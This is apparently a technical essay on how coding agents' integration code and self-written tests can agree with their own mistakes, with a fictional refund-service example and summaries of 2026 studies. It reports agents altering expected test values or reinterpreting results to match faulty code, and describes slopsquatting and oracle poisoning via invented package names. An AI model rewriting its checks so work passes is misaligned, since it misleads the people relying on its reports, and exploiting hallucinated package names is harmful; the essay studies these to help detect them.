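# Checking agent-built integrations against real interfaces

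## Integrations, mocks and what a check can compare

An integration is code that connects a program to a package or service that other people maintain. A web shop that refunds customers through a payment company has one, and so does a weather app that fetches forecasts from a national weather office. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code with little supervision, now write a good deal of this code and the tests for it. Whether an integration works depends on facts about somebody else's software. If an agent gets such a fact wrong in the code, it can easily repeat the mistake in the tests, which then pass even though the integration doesn't work. A confabulated dependency is a package, address, field or behaviour that the code relies on but that does not exist as the agent assumed.

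### Packages and web API calls

A package is a bundle of code published under a name, usually in a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, so that other people can install it. A program imports the package and calls its functions, which run inside the program. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, Python stops with an error when it reaches that line, and in many other languages the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

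A service runs on somebody else's machines, so a program can only interact with it by exchanging messages. The rules for those messages make up the service's web API (application programming interface). Nearly all web APIs use HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke) defines the client as the program that sends requests and the server as the program that answers them. A request has a method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something, and a target, which is a URL. Header fields carry extra information, such as the secret key that identifies the caller, and the body carries the content. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination of method and URL an endpoint and lists four places where a call's parameters may go: the path of the URL, the query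 string after its question mark, the headers and the body.

A request for a $20 refund could look like this:

```
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.refunds.example
Authorization: Bearer SECRET_KEY
Content-Type: application/json

{"payment": "pay_81", "amount": 2000}
```

The response starts with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s mean a fault in the request, and codes in the 500s mean a fault on the server. A body usually follows, such as `{"id": "ref_5", "amount": 2000, "status": "succeeded"}`. The client has only the status code and this content to judge whether the server did what it asked. Fielding and colleagues state explicitly that HTTP hides how a service works behind the interface, so the client can receive a 200 even when the server has refunded the wrong amount.

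A wrong field name in that body differs from a wrong function name because `"amount"` is just a string, and the programming language accepts any string there. The actual list of fields is kept outside the code, most often in an OpenAPI document. This is a schema, meaning a machine-readable description of the requests and responses an interface allows. Maninger and colleagues stress that the provider can change this document without anyone touching the client's code. The errors they list for language models include choosing the wrong endpoint, leaving out required arguments and inventing arguments the API does not have.

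### A refund service and five faulty clients

In a fictional example, a customer has paid a shop $100 and should get $20 back through a refund service. The shop's client, which an agent wrote, sends the service a POST request with the payment's identifier and an optional field `amount`, an integer in cents. Leaving out `amount` refunds the whole payment. The service ignores fields it doesn't recognise. Its reply contains a status of "succeeded", "pending" or "failed". A GET request to the same URL returns the shop's earlier refunds, ten to a page with the newest first, and a flag `has_more` that indicates whether another page follows.

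Most of these rules have counterparts in the documentation of Stripe, a large payment company. In *Create a refund*, `amount` is an optional positive integer in the smallest currency unit. *Refund and cancel payments* shows a sample request that refunds a payment without specifying an amount, then adds `amount=1000` to refund $10 of it.

The agent could get this client wrong in many ways. Five versions, with one fault each, cover a useful range:

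- Version A imports a package, `refund_service_sdk`, that nobody has ever published. Installation fails on any clean machine.
- Version B sends `"amount_cents": 2000`. The service ignores the unknown field, finds no `amount`, and refunds $100.
- Version C sends `"amount": 20`. The name and the type are right, and the customer gets 20 cents.
- Version D treats the reply "pending" as a finished refund. It closes the case and tells the customer that the money has gone out, which may turn out to be false.
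- Version E lists earlier refunds before it sends a new one, to avoid paying twice, but reads only the first page. If the earlier refund for this payment is on page two, the customer gets a second $20.

Faults D and E could both occur with the real interface. For D, Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five possible statuses: pending, requires action, succeeded, failed and canceled. A card refund can stay pending because the shop's balance is too low to cover it. If the customer's bank can't process a refund, the money can take up to 30 days to return to the shop, which then has to find another way to pay the customer. For E, Stripe's *List all refunds* gives a default of 10 refunds per request and a maximum of 100. To get the rest, a client has to send the identifier of the last refund it received and request the ones after it.

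Some of the five are easier to notice than others. Version A fails with an obvious error the first time anyone deploys it. B and C get a success code but transfer the wrong amount on every partial refund. D causes harm only when a pending refund never goes through, and E only once the shop has made more than ten refunds. A developer who tries version E by hand on a new test account with three refunds will see nothing wrong.

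### How a unit test passes version B

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. It should be quick and give the same result every time, which is hard if the code moves money. *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly's chapter in a book on software engineering at Google, gives the example of a credit card service, where testing against the real service could incur transaction fees. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) adds that another team may own the service, or that it may be hard to set up in a test environment. So the test replaces the service with a stand-in, called a mock. Specialists distinguish dummies, stubs, spies, mocks and fakes, but developers tend to use "mock" for all of them, as does *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026).

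*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a test of this kind into three parts. The mock object replaces the dependency. The stub sets what the mock returns. The mock assertion checks which arguments the code called the mock with, how often, and in what order. In the paper's example, a function charges a card and tries again if the bank's server times out. The stub makes the mock return one timeout and then a success. A faulty version of the function charges the card again after the success. It still returns "true", so a check of the final result misses the fault. The mock assertion catches it because it allows exactly two calls to the bank.

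So mocks do find real bugs. The bug in that example is in the client's own logic, though, and the test's author knew how the bank behaves. Here is what happens with version B, where the author doesn't. (Both files leave out the secret key for brevity.)

```python
# client.py
import requests
URL = "https://api.refunds.example/v1/refunds"

def refund(payment, cents):
    body = {"payment": payment, "amount_cents": cents}
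    reply = requests.post(URL, json=body)
    return reply.json()["status"]
```

```python
# test_client.py
from unittest.mock import patch
import client

def test_refunds_twenty_dollars():
    with patch("client.requests.post") as post:
        post.return_value.json.return_value = {"status": "succeeded"}
        assert client.refund("pay_81", 2000) == "succeeded"
        post.assert_called_once_with(
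            client.URL,
            json={"payment": "pay_81", "amount_cents": 2000})
```

The `patch` line replaces the function that sends HTTP requests with a mock, so nothing leaves the machine. The next line is the stub, which sets the reply to "succeeded" whatever the client sends. The client builds its body with `amount_cents`, and the mock returns the prepared reply. The last statement checks that the body contained `amount_cents`, which it did, so the test passes even though the shop loses $80 each time in production.

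If somebody corrects the client to send `amount`, the test fails. An agent told to keep the tests passing might well put the bug back.

According to the documentation of Python's standard mock library, *unittest.mock*, "auto-speccing" gives a mock the same attributes and call signatures as the object it replaces, so that wrong use fails in the test as it would in production. This is an external check on function calls, but the test for version B would still pass. The object copied there would be `requests.post`, whose signature accepts a JSON body without restricting its fields. Even version A can pass a unit test, because Python allows a test to register a mock under the name of the missing package, and the import then succeeds.

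None of this is specific to agents. Yu (2018), in *Exercise Service Call Contracts in Tests*, gives an example from Google's testing blog that is nearly version B. A test mocks a cloud storage service and checks that the client uploads a file of type "plain/text". Yu points out that this may not be a valid file type (the usual name is "text/plain"), and the mock cannot show whether it is. Trenk and Bly use the word fidelity for how closely a stand-in's behaviour resembles the real thing, and say that stubbing does not guarantee it. The main difference with agents is that they add mocks more often. Hora and Robbes examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes to code) from 2025 and found that, among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The gap varied by project and was negligible in repositories with few agent commits.

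### The oracle problem

A test's oracle is whatever determines whether the test's result is right or wrong. In version B, the oracle is the two assertions. The term goes back to William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, collects 694 publications on the difficulty of getting a good oracle, dated from 1978 to 2012. It describes the problem as distinguishing, for a given input, a system's correct behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect. Generating inputs is comparatively easy to automate, but determining the right outputs isn't. Where no other oracle is available, a person has to judge the output.

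Their definitions fit the refund client well. An oracle D takes a record *a* of what a test did to the system and what it observed, and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some records. The "ground truth" G is an imaginary oracle that always has the right answer. D is sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*), so that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is correct. The test for version B is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts a client that refunds $100 and rejects the corrected one.

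More tests of the same kind would not fix this, because the problem is the source of the verdict. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) distinguish seven sources of authority that one could point to in defending an oracle's verdict. The three that matter most here are a specification, the existing code, and the model's own knowledge. Two assertions can look identical even though one encodes a written specification and the other a language model's guess. An oracle that relies on the existing code will catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. If the agent wrote the test for version B by reading its own client or from memory, then the test's authority is that client or that memory, and neither can establish what the service calls its field.

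In 42 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle used no specification. This count doesn't measure how developers work, and only two of the studies concerned web APIs. They also describe their ranking of sources as a conceptual claim, not an experimental result. The question still seems to me the right one for integrations, where somebody knows the answer, unlike in much other software.

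### Four things to compare

For the refund client, four things can agree or disagree: the client, the agent's mocks and tests, the published description of the service, and the provider, meaning the service as it actually behaves. For a package, the description is the registry entry and the documentation, and the installed code takes the provider's place.

Internal coherence is agreement between the client and the agent's own mocks and tests. A passing unit test establishes that much. Every other comparison brings in an external reference, something the agent did not write. Four things make six pairs, so five are left:

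| Pair | What agreement means | A check that compares them |
|---|---|---|
| Client and mocks or tests | Internal coherence | The agent's unit tests |
| Client and description | The client uses only what the description allows | Looking up a package in its registry; checking requests against a schema |
| Client and provider | The real service does what the client needs | Running the client against the service |
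| Mocks and description | The mocked replies are ones the description allows | Checking mocks against a schema, or generating them from it |
| Mocks and provider | The service would give the mocked replies | Contract tests, which replay a client's example requests to the provider |
| Description and provider | The service behaves as its description says | Conformance tests |

The second and fourth pairs depend on the last, even though the last doesn't involve the agent's work. A client that perfectly matches an out-of-date description will fail in production. Mughal and Bilal raise the same concern about specifications in general, noting that a defective one can deserve less trust than a well-tested implementation.

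A check should compare an integration with the provider's description as well as the live service, because what the service does today may include behavior that nobody has promised to keep. Asif and colleagues built a system that generates mocks from a service's specification and deliberately includes replies that the specification allows but the current service doesn't produce. Suppose the refund service returned "succeeded" for every request this year, although its documentation also listed "pending". Version D would then match the provider in every test anyone ran, and only a comparison with the documentation would reveal the fault.

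## Why an agent's own tests agree with its mistakes

In version B, the client sends `amount_cents` and the test expects `amount_cents`, so the test doesn't catch the client's mistake. An agent usually writes the client and the test in separate steps, often with an instruction in between to test the code thoroughly. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that tests written in the second step often miss mistakes made in the first.

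### How one mistake reaches the client, the mock and the test

A language model generates text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text already present, called the context. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add partial refunds but doesn't supply the service's documentation. The model guesses a field name, `amount_cents`, based on the many payment interfaces it saw in training. When the developer then asks for unit tests, the client is the only text in the context that gives a field name, so the assertion repeats it. The stub has to return something the client can read, so the agent shapes the response to fit the client's last line, which looks up `"status"`. The agent runs the test and it passes. That result also enters the context, where it looks like evidence that the client is right.

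An agent's tests can repeat its mistakes for two reasons. The faulty code is in the context, so the model can copy from it when writing the tests. The model also brings the same assumptions to the tests that it brought to the code. Deleting the client and asking the same model for tests in a new conversation would prevent the copying, but the model might well write `amount_cents` again, because whatever suggested that name in training still influences it.

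### Tests with and without the faulty code in view

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the copying. They first collected faulty programs from five language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 (70B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks came from three public collections of Python problems, each with a written description, a reference solution and a set of tests. Every model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers ran these against the collection's own tests and kept the ones that gave a wrong output at least once. They threw out programs that crashed and those that failed more than half of the tests, since almost any test would expose the latter. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

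They then imitated an ordinary session with a coding assistant. The conversation began with the task, one of the stored faulty programs stood in for the model's answer, and the next message asked for unit tests. For comparison, the same model wrote tests in a new conversation with only the task description. Both times, the model could repair tests that didn't compile, but it couldn't revise assertions after seeing the program fail them. A suite detected a fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. A test with a wrong expected value doesn't count, because it fails on the reference solution.

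When the model had seen the faulty code, as it has in the usual session, its tests detected about 14% of the faults, against 25% for tests written from the description alone. The difference was statistically significant for each model and ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. (The paper gives the average as 11.7 points, although its five figures have a mean of 12.7.) The improvement is worthwhile, but three quarters of the faulty programs still go undetected, presumably in some cases because the model would repeat its mistake even without seeing the code. The 14% detection rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary bugs, because the researchers deliberately chose the hardest fault they could find for each task.

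When the models received both the description and the faulty code, their tests' fault detection rate was on average 13.2 points lower than with the description alone, and only 1.9 points higher than with the code alone. The description made little difference once the models had the code. Asking them to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct their own tests didn't help either. All three approaches stayed 13 to 16 points behind using the description alone.

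Test count and line coverage don't explain why some suites found more faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, and the smaller set found more faults. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was above 92% in all but one of the 35 combinations of model and method. The likely explanation is the expected values in the assertions, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't directly measure whether those values were correct.

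Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) did look at this in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. Their study is larger, but it isn't independent confirmation, since two of the authors and all five models are the same. The models wrote 233,300 programs, of which 73,785 were faulty, and the researchers kept the hardest fault per task for each model, 6,066 in all. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently, and it detects the fault if its assertion also fails on the faulty program. Depending on how the researchers selected the tests, the suites triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults and detected 1 to 2%. The models often found an input that exposed the bug but wrote the wrong expected output for it.

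The researchers then tried to correct the tests' expected answers. They took inputs known to trigger a fault, hid the code, and had the models write new assertions from the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 points on average. In the best case, GPT-5-mini on one of the collections, it rose from 1% to 28.6%. Even with the right inputs, the corrected suites found at most about 30% of these hard faults.

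Oddly, the only suites that improved were those selected by mutation testing, which plants small artificial bugs and checks whether the tests detect them. Suites selected by coverage performed almost the same as before. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged inputs, but the assertions had changed, and detection depends on those. The 30% ceiling is probably a better guide than the individual figures below it.

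### Why writing tests first helps less with an integration

All of these results come from general programming tasks. Some of the tasks use libraries, but none involves a client for an outside service, and excluding programs that crash would have removed a fault like version A. For general programming, the results are a fairly good argument for having an agent write its tests before its code, or at least in a separate conversation, but the argument is weaker for integrations.

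The extra catches in these collections come from the task description, which a person wrote and which states what the function should return. Hiding the code forces the model to rely on that external reference. A request for an integration is usually more like "let support staff refund part of a payment through our refund service", which describes what the shop wants but not the service's field names. A model that writes the test first still has to get a field name from the same training that produced `amount_cents`. The test passes if the model guesses the same name in both the test and the code. If the guesses differ, the test usefully fails, but the failure doesn't show which name is wrong.

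However, a description evidently doesn't have to be precise to be useful. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with descriptions deliberately made vague, incomplete or badly formatted. Tests from these descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests from the original description plus the code.

But this part of the experiment used short, introductory Python problems. If a problem vaguely asks for the second-largest number in a list, a model can fill the gaps from general knowledge, because most people would agree on what the function should do. A field name, by contrast, is arbitrary, so the refund service could have used `amount`, `value` or `refund_total`, and the purpose of a refund doesn't favour any of them.

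Models can also invent interfaces in their tests when they have seen no code. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) had models write tests from task descriptions only, then sorted 100 of the invalid tests by cause. The largest group, 28 tests, required behaviour that wasn't in the description. Another 19 used a wrong API or function call, and some of them called functions that don't exist.

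For the refund client, the five versions would fare differently:

- Version A gains nothing, because a test can mock the missing package whether it comes before or after the code.
- Versions B and C depend on a name and a unit that the request doesn't give. "Refund $20" is no help in deciding between 20 and 2000.
- Versions D and E are more hopeful. The request might well say "tell the customer once the money has gone out" or "never refund the same payment twice", and a model that works from this text knows what to test for. It still has to know that a refund can be "pending" and that the list comes in pages of ten. A stub that returns three earlier refunds on a single page will let version E through.

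Most of these objections no longer apply if the developer pastes the service's documentation into the request. The model then has a description of the interface that it didn't write, so keeping the code out of view should help as much as it did in the experiments.

### When agents check their own work

The experiments above fix the order of the steps and stop the model from changing its assertions once the tests run. A working agent can run its code, write more tests, and revise either the code or the tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined what agents do with this freedom on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. Six models worked through each task five times in each of two agent frameworks, for a total of 1,020 trials. In 249 of these, the agent finished and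 submitted code that failed an independent evaluation.

In 71 of the 249 failed trials (28.5%), the code and the agent's check shared an error or an assumption that the agent had never validated. One task asked for the stress in a metal bar that hardens as it deforms. The model Kimi K3 misread one of the material parameters and used the same misreading to work out the expected results. The program passed the model's tests but failed four of the five independent checks. This closely resembles version B, except that the error involves a material parameter instead of a field name.

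A worse failure occurred in roughly another 30 trials (the categories overlap), where the agent had a test that conflicted with its code and changed the test or reinterpreted the result to fit the code. In one, Kimi K3 had written down a correct expected stress, saw that its program produced a different value, and replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the faulty output. An agent that "repairs" the refund test by putting `amount_cents` back would do the same thing.

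Shared errors weren't the most common problem. About 73% of the failed trials tested too few situations, and about 70% relied on checks too general to establish that the numbers were right. These percentages cover only failed trials, so they don't measure how often agents fool themselves overall. Three language models labeled each trial. They agreed on the full set of labels in 104 cases, and a fourth model settled the other 145, so the figure of 71 is best taken as an estimate.

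Integrations would probably do worse on this count, because an agent that builds a refund client from memory has no specification to consult. The finite element tasks came with detailed specifications, including the equations, so an agent that doubted its reading of a parameter could have checked it.

### Do agents use too many mocks?

With an integration, the shared assumption is usually in a mock, so it matters how often agents write them. Hora and Robbes found that agents add mocks more often than other contributors do. They collected 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained configuration files for a coding agent. They counted a commit as an agent's if its author or co-author field named one, as a test commit if it touched a test file, and as adding a mock if it introduced an identifier containing a word such as "mock", "stub", "spy", "dummy" or "fake". They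 checked samples by hand and found that the method had correctly labeled all 500 agent commits and 94 of 100 mock commits.

The shares given earlier, 36% for agents and 26% for others, cover only commits that changed tests (3,934 of 11,035 and 40,966 of 158,326), although the paper's abstract loosely presents them as shares of all commits. The shares of all commits are about 8% for agents and 3.4% for others. This relative gap is wider because agents also change tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% for others.

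Part of the gap between 36% and 26% reflects which projects use agents heavily. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for other contributors in the same repository, which the paper classes as a small effect. The comparison is also less precise because developers who use an agent without crediting it are counted in the other group.

Mocks have legitimate uses, so this evidence alone doesn't show that agents mock too much. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which 83% of the tests with mocks replaced a dependency that was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable, and a payment service can easily be all three. Some projects also ask for mocks. Home Assistant, a large home automation project, instructs coding agents to mock external APIs with realistic data, and agents made 61 mock commits there, among the most in the sample.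 In contrast, the browser-use project bans mocks for everything except language models.

Counting identifiers also doesn't show whether a mock replaces the system clock or a payment service, or whether somebody copied its replies from the documentation or the agent made them up. Hora and Robbes acknowledge this and leave it to later work to study whether the mocks do harm. For an integration, the source of a mock's replies matters much more than the number of mocks.

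### Mocks that run but return the wrong values

Ning and colleagues tested the quality of mocks directly. They built 165 tasks from real Java and Python projects, each with a test suite whose mocks, stubs and mock assertions developers had written and checked. They removed those parts and had six language models and three coding agents fill them back in. The agents (mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code) all ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, so only the tools around the model differed. The researchers also deleted the code of the replaced dependencies from the agents' workspace, which is roughly like working with an outside service, whose code the agent never sees.

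Being able to run the tests helped the agents to get them to pass. On the Java tasks, 44% of the tests passed when the model worked alone, and between 71% and 89% when it worked inside an agent. Whether the mocks behaved like the developers' mocks is another matter. The study scores this from 0 to 100, combining the share of generated stubs that match a reference stub with the share of reference stubs that the agent reproduced. These are the results for stubs on the Python tasks:

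| | Right method replaced | Right method and right return value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro alone | 84 | 64 |
| The three agents, on average | 69 | 49 |

The agents did worse than the bare model on both counts, and the return value was harder to get right than the method for the agents and the model alike. mini-SWE-agent scored only 49 on stubs even though 96% of its Python suites passed in full, so the low scores are not just due to agents that ran out of time and delivered nothing. More working time raised the pass rates somewhat but did not improve the match with the reference mocks. In Java, the agents did better than the models, with stubs that scored 69 on average, against 62 for the six models working alone.

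This makes sense because a test run shows an agent only the mistakes that cause failures. If a stub has the wrong type, the test crashes and the agent repairs the stub. But when a stub returns a plausible but wrong value, and the assertion expects whatever follows from that value, the test passes and the agent has no reason to change anything. In the refund client, a stub that always returns "succeeded" runs without error and will never expose version D.

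The scores have a limitation that affects how much they can prove. The researchers compared each mock with one that a developer had written, not with the real dependency. A stub that returns a different but equally realistic value counts as a miss. So a score of 49 doesn't mean that half of the stubs would mislead anybody, and a high score wouldn't guarantee that the real dependency behaves that way. (Simulated services raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

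### A second model as tester

If a model's tests repeat its own mistakes, the obvious remedy is to have a different model write them. Hamdi and colleagues tried this as an exploratory addition to their study. One model wrote the code and another wrote the tests, in separate conversations. The tester received the task specification and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. It sent written feedback to the coder, kept its tests from round to round, and alone decided when to submit. The tester therefore could not copy from the source code, and using two models might also reduce shared assumptions.

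With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 6 of 85 submissions failed the independent evaluation, compared with 10 of 85 when the roles were reversed. The first set-up had the best scores in the study, including an estimated 88.8% chance that three attempts in a row would succeed.

It is harder to tell how much of this improvement is due to the second model. When each model wrote the program in one go, without running anything, the reported success rates imply 15 failures in 85 for Astra and 11 for Fable. With a tester, Astra's failures fell to 6 but Fable's fell only to 10, even though Astra had been the best test writer of 15 models in a separate trial. The study also did not pair any model with a second copy of itself, so the improvement could have come from the separate conversations, the hidden source code or the extra rounds of work rather than from having two different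 models.

One of the recorded successes also shows why the result may not carry over to integrations. Fable had written a program to calculate the deformation of a rubber-like material, and its output matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra then tested the program against the physical rule that if the whole boundary of an object shifts by the same distance, the inside has to shift with it. The program failed, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative. Astra could work out the right answer from physics alone, but no such rule determines the name of a field in a refund request.

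Different models may also make the same mistakes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared errors in programs written by language models and by people, and found that the models' errors were much more tightly clustered. Tests largely generated by models were also much worse at catching human bugs than model bugs. When three models wrote 50 tests for each problem, the tests often caught fewer than 60% of the incorrect human submissions, and the models' own solutions passed these tests much more easily than the official ones. The test-writing trials used competition problems and models from the DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are now old, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

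Ma and colleagues also give a formula for what correlation between tests costs. Let *p* be the average chance that one test catches a given error, and *ρ* the average correlation between tests, so that *ρ* is high if they tend to catch and miss the same things. Then *n* tests are worth only about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. However many tests one adds, the chance of catching the error levels off at about

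1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*)

If *p* = 0.1, fifty independent tests would catch the error more than 99% of the time. With *ρ* = 0.2, the same fifty tests are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones and catch it about 39% of the time, and adding more tests cannot raise that above 41%. The formula is for tests with random inputs and correct expected answers, so it applies only by analogy to tests from several models. For version B, if every test expects `amount_cents`, *p* is zero and no number of tests will catch the error.

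Voting doesn't solve this problem. Taherkhani and colleagues had one model write many programs and many tests, ran every program against every test, and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. They scored each group by multiplying the number of tests it passed by the square root of the number of programs in it. They then took a reference program from the highest-scoring group and discarded every test it failed. The method worked quite well on ordinary programming tasks, where 84% to 91% of the tests it kept were valid, compared with 51% to 77% before filtering.

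Suppose that eight out of ten generated refund clients send the wrong field name, `amount_cents`, and two send the right one, `amount`. Five tests expect the wrong name and one expects the right name. The wrong group scores 5 × √8, or about 14.1, and the right group scores 1 × √2, or about 1.4, so the method keeps the five wrong tests and discards the only correct one. Using several models instead of one would change the outcome only if most of them generated the right name.

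A second model can still be worth its cost for an integration, mainly when its tests disagree with the first model's code. If the coder writes `amount_cents` and the tester expects `amount`, at least one of them is wrong, and somebody can look up which. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because two models with similar training can easily make the same guess. Agreement with a contract or verifier that an agent wrote from memory is weak evidence for the same reason. But a tester with the refund service's documentation in its context can catch version B even if it is the same model as the coder.

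## Checking that packages and functions exist

Package registries are the easiest external reference to use, because they are public and a script can query them. The script collects the name of every package the agent's code installs or imports and looks each one up. It then installs the packages and checks whether they contain the functions the code calls and whether those functions accept the arguments the code passes. The lookup catches version A of the refund client, because nobody has published `refund_service_sdk`. The later steps catch calls to functions that a real package never had or no longer has.

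### Why a clean install exposes version A

Suppose the agent's test for version A begins like this:

```python
import sys
from unittest.mock import MagicMock

sys.modules["refund_service_sdk"] = MagicMock()
import client_a   # this file imports refund_service_sdk
```

Python checks `sys.modules`, its table of already loaded modules, before searching the disk, so the import in `client_a` finds the mock. A `MagicMock` supplies almost any function the code calls on it, so the rest of the invented package also appears to work.

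A clean install leaves out the mock, along with anything that happens to be on the developer's machine:

```
python -m venv clean
clean/bin/pip install -r requirements.txt
clean/bin/python -c "import client_a"
```

The first command creates an empty environment. The second installs the packages that the project lists, and for version A it stops with an error because PyPI has no package of that name. If the agent forgot to list the package, the install succeeds and the third command fails instead, so both are worth running. These commands can still miss an import inside a function, because Python doesn't execute it until something calls the function.

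The install should run in an isolated container. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that `pip install` can execute arbitrary code from the package, so installing a package to test whether it is genuine may run an attacker's program. A registry lookup is a safer first step because it only reads information about the package.

### Matching imports to packages

A lookup can wrongly flag a real package as nonexistent, because a Python package's name often differs from the name that code imports. For example, code that uses `opencv-python` contains `import cv2`, and code that uses `Pillow` contains `import PIL`. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, therefore accepts a name that appears only in import statements if a published mapping links it to a real package. This rule doesn't cover names in install commands, because pip fetches whatever is registered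 under that exact name. For each model, the rule cleared between 144 and 207 names that would otherwise have been counted as invented.

Raj and Sahu (2026) had the same problem on a larger scale in *Names Can Hurt*. The first version of their detector rejected a small model's answers to 79% of prompts, partly because it picked up words like "github" from ordinary English sentences. Better extraction and a mapping of 24 import names lowered this to about 29%, though on a larger set of prompts.

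### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!*, a 2024 study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. According to Churilov's summary, an average of 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. About half of the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model had written the rest. The models produced 199,840 answers in Python and JavaScript. In November, for the fourth version of the paper, Churilov checked the names against the live registries, using two independent lookup methods each for PyPI and npm. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find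 it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with the date of the answer, and still counted it as invented if it was published after the answer.

Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. The best model of 2026 did about as well as the best of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%), but the open model in the study, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer does worse than the commercial ones. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low.

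The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for npm. About half of these are one character away from a real package. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared the most, with 344 out of 1,005. Because different models can invent the same name, checking with a second model can't replace the lookup.

How often models invent packages depends heavily on what people ask for. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) tested six models, including the small and old CodeLlama 7B, and found no invented packages in 1,134 answers to ordinary Python tasks, which mostly use popular libraries. When the prompts asked for niche or made-up libraries, about 41% of 600 answers imported a package that didn't exist, often because the prompt had named it. The rate for an integration with a little-known refund service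 is probably somewhere between the two.

All of these figures come from single answers by models that couldn't run anything, and Churilov leaves agents out. An agent that tries to install `refund_service_sdk` gets an error within seconds and can then search for the real package or call the service over HTTP. So the rate at which agents deliver code like version A is presumably well below 3.6% to 5.0%. But the error only helps if the agent attempts the install. In a sandbox without network access, every install fails, so the agent may reasonably attribute the error to the sandbox and mock the package.

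### When the name exists but the package is wrong

The lookup's main weakness is that anyone can register an unclaimed name. If a stranger published a package called `refund_service_sdk` tomorrow, version A would install and import without errors, and the stranger's code would run with access to the shop's payment key. Registering a name because language models tend to invent it is called slopsquatting.

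An invented package name can spread before anyone registers it, as a case from January 2026 shows. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, an article by Eriksen for the security company Aikido, describes `react-codeshift`, a package that had never existed but whose name plausibly blends two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen traced the name to a single change from October 2025 that added 47 machine-written "skills", which are files of instructions for coding agents, to a public repository. Two of the files contained instructions to run `npx react-codeshift`, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it immediately. Other people copied the files, and 237 repositories contained the command by the time Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers from taking it.

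Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated scanners fetch every new package. After that it had one to four a day, while an unused package usually has none. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but download counts don't show who or what made the requests. The mistake in the 237 repositories was made once and then copied. Looking up the package when the files were first published would have caught the mistake before it spread, but the same lookup passes today because the package now exists.

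In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) trained two DeepSeek coding models to stop inventing packages. During training, a program looked up each package name in the model's output on PyPI. Training then made the models more likely to produce names that existed and less likely to produce names that didn't. If an attacker registers an invented name before the lookup, the program labels it as valid, and training reinforces a name it should suppress. The paper calls this oracle poisoning and notes that nothing in the process would reveal it. The term also fits any other check that relies on the registry to decide whether a package is valid, including a plain lookup before installation.

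In Churilov's data, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 package names that did not exist when a model wrote them, or roughly 1%, within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some people register such names to protect them. The list of 104 shared names had been public by accident for most of this time, but people registered those names no more often than the rest (1 of 104 against 24 of 2,178). The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication. More worryingly, at least 23 names that the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

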